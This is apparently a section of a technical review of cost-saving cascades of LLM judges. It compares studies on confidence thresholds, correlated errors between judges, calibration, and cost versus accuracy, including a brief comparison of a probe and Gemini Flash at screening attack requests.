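Li and colleagues recommend choosing the threshold with about 100 labelled items from the workload. The developer runs both judges on these items and works out what the cascade would have done at each threshold. At a given threshold, an item scores −1 if GPT-6 alone would get it right and the cascade would get it wrong, +1 if the reverse is true, and 0 otherwise. The simplest rule is to pick the lowest threshold at which the average score is at least −0.02, which means the cascade is at most 2 percentage points less accurate than GPT-6 alone on these items.

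This rule is risky. When Li and colleagues repeatedly drew small samples from RewardBench and JudgeBench, the chosen threshold lowered accuracy on the remaining pairs by more than two points in 40 to 50 percent of draws. This also happened in practice with GPT-5.6 as the fallback judge. The 96 pairs, only 32 of which came from JudgeBench, led to a threshold of 0.7, which lowered accuracy on JudgeBench by 4.8 points.

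A safer rule allows for chance by requiring

average − 1.645 × *s* / √*n* ≥ −2 points

where *n* is the number of labels and *s* is the standard deviation of the scores. On the 100 labelled PPE pairs, a threshold of 0.9 lost two pairs and gained none. The average was −2 points, so it passed the simple rule. But *s* was about 14 points, and −2 − 1.645 × 14 / 10 is about −4.3, so it failed the safer one. Even a single lost pair would have failed, at about −2.6. The threshold of 0.95 lost none and passed.

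With about 100 labels, the safer rule cut the risk of losing more than two points to about 5 percent. Setting separate thresholds for the two benchmarks cut it to 0.6 percent. However, if the cascade and GPT-6 do equally well on all 100 items, *s* is zero and the formula leaves no margin for chance, even though such a sample is still consistent with a loss of about 3 points. The simulation also drew its samples and test pairs from the same pool, so it can't show what happens when the workload changes.

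Requiring a formal guarantee on the error rate reduces the share of cases that can be kept. Rafe and Das tested JEV on sorting customer requests into 150 categories. With a threshold chosen on other data, JEV could keep 93 percent of the requests with about 5 percent errors. When they required 90 percent confidence that the error rate would stay below 5 percent, it could keep only 53 percent.

### Where JEV's confidence helps and where it fails

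JEV was within about two points of GPT-6 on chat quality, on whether to refuse a request, and on whether supplied evidence supports an answer. It was 13 points behind on code, 14 on maths and 28 on logic puzzles. A cascade can make up for such gaps if it escalates most of the cases JEV gets wrong, and on JudgeBench the escalated pairs included 90 percent of JEV's errors.

Misleading style, where the worse answer is the more elaborate one, is harder to deal with. JEV was wrong about 26 of the 151 such pairs to which it gave a confidence between 0.90 and 0.95 (17 percent), compared with 7 of 136 (5 percent) when the two answers had the same style. With a threshold of 0.9, the cascade would score one point lower than GPT-6 on the misleading pairs. A threshold of 0.99 would remove the loss, but the cascade would then escalate 76 percent of those pairs.

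JEV's confidence was also a poor indicator of whether its verdict was right on pairs that tested whether an answer followed explicit formatting instructions. A randomly chosen right verdict had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one only 57 percent of the time, compared with 69 to 81 percent on the other kinds of PPE question.

No confidence threshold helps when the judges assess free-form prose without a reference text. JEV agreed with 53.5 percent of the human labels on whether a response contained made-up claims, yet its average confidence was 0.91. GPT-5.4 agreed with 56 percent, with an average confidence of 0.96, so escalating to it would mostly have raised the cost.

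The number of choices also matters. When JEV had to pick the best of four answers, the cascade escalated 71 percent of the questions at a threshold of 0.9, but at 0.5 it escalated 20 percent and still matched GPT-6. The work of Li, Zhou and colleagues also suggests that a threshold tuned for pairs may not suit longer lists.

Other cheap judges made worse first stages. Gemini 3 Flash and the open model GPT-OSS 120B lost little accuracy on RewardBench but lost 4.4 and 7.4 points on JudgeBench. GPT-4.1 mini stayed within a point of GPT-6 on both, but its confidence was so uninformative that the cascade let it decide only 8 percent of the JudgeBench pairs, which saved less than 2 percent of the fee.

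### When the fallback judge repeats the mistakes

In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch seem to reach the opposite conclusion about JEV, finding that its cascades mainly cut costs and add almost no accuracy. They used 5,003 judgments from nine test sets in which human raters assessed essays, chemistry answers, chatbot conversations and other texts against written criteria. The other judges were cheaper, faster models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek.

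A test for correlated errors used JEV's 12 most confident mistakes from each of the seven sets with rating scales. Three language models judged the same 84 cases, and 242 of their 252 verdicts (96 percent) repeated JEV's wrong answer. If the errors were independent, about 50 percent would have repeated it. That baseline is how often each model gave the same wrong rating to other texts with the same criterion and human label. It is high because JEV and the language models all tended to rate lower than people did.

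Some of these judgments may have been wrongly counted as mistakes. Among texts rated by several people, the raters had disagreed with one another on 62 of JEV's 72 confident errors. The raters may also have followed conventions that the judges' written criteria left out. But the judges also made the same mistakes as one another on some texts where the raters all agreed, so disputed labels can't explain all of the shared mistakes.

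Rao and Callison-Burch then worked out what cascades would have achieved. They compared each cascade with the best single judge for that test set, which could be JEV itself. The table shows cascades that start with JEV, with thresholds chosen on half of the texts and tested on the other half. The last column gives the cost of a cascade tuned to match the best language model, as a share of that model's cost.

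| Test set | Accuracy against best single judge | Cost of matching best language model |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry answers | −1.0 | 6.6% |
| Health advice | +1.5 | 15.6% |
| Learners' essays | −0.1 | 99.8% |
| Single chatbot turns | −7.3 | 45.5% |
| Whole chatbot conversations | −0.9 | 77.9% |
| Assistant replies | −0.9 | 35.6% |
| Long answers | +0.6 | 39.0% |
| Replies about a topic | −0.7 | 47.5% |
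| Replies in character | +0.8 | 31.3% |

The savings are large on seven of the nine sets, but the accuracy gains are small or negative. Even with thresholds optimized on the same texts used for scoring, no JEV-first cascade gained more than 2.7 points in any version of the experiment with the cheaper fallback models. With more expensive fallback models, the largest gain over the best judge from either price range was 1.7 points.

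On the essays, JEV matched the human rating only 13 percent of the time, and its confidence was no better than chance at identifying those matches, so the cascade had to escalate almost everything. The large loss on chatbot turns came instead from how the question was worded. The best single judge there was JEV with a numerical scale, while the cascade used JEV with named options. Rewording the question improved accuracy more than adding a second judge did.

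These results are compatible with those of Li and colleagues, who asked whether a cascade could keep GPT-6's accuracy for less money. Rao and Callison-Burch asked whether a cascade could be more accurate than any judge alone. Errors that the judges share make that harder, but they make it easier for a cascade to match GPT-6's accuracy.

Suppose a cheap judge keeps 700 of 1,000 items and gets 50 of them wrong. If the fallback judge would have made 45 of the same mistakes, keeping these items loses only 5 correct verdicts. If the fallback judge would also have been wrong about 8 items that the cheap judge got right, the cascade gets 3 more items right than the fallback judge alone, a gain of 0.3 percentage points. If the fallback judge would have repeated only 25 of the mistakes, the cascade would lose 25 correct verdicts and gain 8, leaving it 1.7 points behind. Shared errors therefore help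 a cascade save money while matching the fallback judge's accuracy, but they leave little room to exceed it.

The two studies also used different fallback judges. Rao and Callison-Burch didn't test a flagship model such as GPT-6, which in the other study correctly judged 60 of the 75 JudgeBench pairs that JEV got wrong. Even GPT-6 shared JEV's other 15 errors, about three times as many as would be expected if their errors were independent. Of the 350 pairs, JEV got only 9 right that GPT-6 got wrong, so choosing between their verdicts could have beaten GPT-6's accuracy by at most 2.6 percentage points.

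Perplexity's Decider is a second decision model, a judge that, like JEV, returns only probabilities. On the essays, cascades starting with the Decider were 17 points more accurate than their fallback judge. But the Decider was already the best single judge on them, so escalating cases to the fallback could only add expense and reduce accuracy.

Matching a fallback judge is also of little use if that judge is poor. On the assistant replies, giving every text the same rating would have matched people's ratings 60 percent of the time, more often than JEV or any of the three cheaper language models did.

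### Training the judges first

A company with plenty of labels can train its own judges. *AutoRelAnnotator* (Rokon, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade at Walmart that uses a five-point scale to grade how closely advertised products match a search. It has three models, with 184 million, 2 billion and 8 billion parameters, and each grades the cases it is confident about. If none is confident enough, the three vote on the grade.

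| Verdict from | Share of cases | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest model | 74.5% | 91.2% |
| Middle model | 12.5% | 86.8% |
| Largest model | 5.9% | 84.5% |
| Vote | 7.1% | 79.2% |

The cascade cost half as much as the largest model alone and was 89.1 percent accurate, compared with 88.9 percent, a difference well within the margin of error. Accuracy depended mostly on training. GPT-4 without special training reached only 68.2 percent, about 20 points below even the smallest trained model.

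Calibration also raised the cascade's score, which was 88.2 percent with the models' raw confidence. Rokon and colleagues corrected each model's confidence separately for each of the five grades, because the models were overconfident about the extreme grades and underconfident about the middle ones. This added 0.9 points, while a single correction for all grades added only 0.3.

The saving may be larger than reported. The models take about 5, 50 and 200 milliseconds per case. According to the table, 25.5 percent of the cases reach the middle model and 13 percent reach the largest, so the average should be 5 + 0.255 × 50 + 0.13 × 200, or about 44 milliseconds. That is about 22 percent of the largest model's time, compared with the reported half. Rokon and colleagues don't explain the difference.

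The system used 1.2 million examples for training and 50,000 for calibration, and Walmart refits the calibration every quarter. At the company's price of 50 cents for a human label, 50,000 labels would cost $25,000. That is reasonable for a system that has produced more than 150 million labels, but it would make no sense for one that produces only a few thousand.

### When the first stage isn't nearly free

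JEV's fee was so small next to GPT-6's that the cost of Li and colleagues' cascade depended almost entirely on what it escalated. Rafe and Das tested pairs of models with closer prices. Their models chose among fixed options, such as where to send a customer's request. This is not strictly judging, but the arithmetic is the same. By the break-even rule, a cascade saves money only if the cheaper model's cost divided by the more expensive model's, plus the share of cases escalated, is below 1.

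| First model → second model | Second model alone | Cascade | Escalated | Share of second model's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| this-that-model → Gemma-4-31B | 94.2% | 94.2% | 30% | 37% |
| JEV → Gemma-4-31B | 94.2% | 94.2% | 26% | 64% |
| Kev-9B → JEV | 91.3% | 91.0% | 56% | 108% |
| Nimble-9B → JEV | 73.2% | 73.2% | 86% | 755% |

The first three rows are for customer requests and the last is for office workflows. JEV costs 38 percent as much as Gemma on the customer requests, so escalating a quarter of them brings the total to 64 percent of Gemma's cost. Nimble-9B costs almost seven times as much as the model it is meant to save money on. Rafe and Das also mention a study by Ibrahim and Zaki in which escalating from JEV to a frontier model cost 56 percent as much as using that model alone, while escalating to an open model under a strict threshold cost 113 percent.

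The best cascade in the table had a hidden advantage because its first model was adapted from one trained on the same customer-request dataset. A developer with labeled data like this may not need a cascade, because a single small classifier trained on those labels reached 95.3 percent. That score is not reliably better than Gemma's 94.2 percent, but the classifier takes only about 58 milliseconds per request on a modest graphics card.

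### A probe and a language model with different weaknesses

Screening requests with a probe gives the largest reported saving. Kramár and colleagues measured a weighted error of 2.64 percent for their chosen probe and 2.04 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model given the same task. Passing about 8 percent of requests from the probe to Flash gave a lower error than either alone. They report that a cascade that beats Flash costs about a fiftieth as much as running Flash on every request. If the 8 percent and the fiftieth describe the same setting, the requests passed to Flash must have been much shorter than average, since running Flash on 8 percent of typical requests would cost about a twelfth as much as running it on all of them.

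According to the formula at the start, the cascade can only have beaten Flash if the probe's mistakes on the requests it kept were less serious than Flash's would have been. Their results when run separately make this plausible. The probe missed 3.0 percent of attacks hidden in very long texts, while Flash missed 6.1 percent. The probe missed 26.3 percent of attacks that built up over several turns, while Flash missed 13.5 percent. Two judges with such different weaknesses can improve on each other in a way that JEV and the cheaper language models could not.

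The saving is much better supported than the gain in accuracy. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, and Kramár and colleagues traced the curve of cost against error on the test data itself. The weighted error also depends mostly on false alarms in ordinary traffic, so a small change in false alarms can outweigh a large change in missed attacks. The low cost follows more directly from the probe's reuse of the main model's computation.

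### Is the saving worth the trouble?

A developer should compare a cascade with other ways of spending less. On the 4,850 benchmark items, GPT-6 cost $7.60 per thousand. GPT-5.6 cost half as much and was more accurate (91.1 percent against 90.0), so switching to it would have saved much of the money without a cascade. Putting JEV in front of GPT-5.6 lowered the cost further, to $1.30 per thousand, with 91.2 percent accuracy, though Li and colleagues picked the cascade's threshold after seeing the results.

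Labels can cost more than a small job saves. On the two new sets, the cascade saved about $4 per thousand pairs. At 50 cents each, 100 labels cost $50, so a workload would need about 12,000 pairs to recover that cost. Labels for difficult maths or code would presumably cost more, and JEV saves least on those tasks.

Savings are best supported for comparing ordinary chat answers and for checking answers against supplied evidence, when the fallback judge is expensive and the developer has about 100 labels from the same workload. Under those conditions, a cascade can cut the fallback judge's bill by more than half while matching that judge's accuracy. For maths, code and logic, a saving of about a quarter is more realistic, and the developer will probably have to escalate most items. The evidence doesn't support using a cascade for prose with no reference text, or for ratings on which the first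 judge's confidence is no better than chance. None of these experiments ended with a human reviewer, so they don't show how much a cascade would save where people make the final decision.
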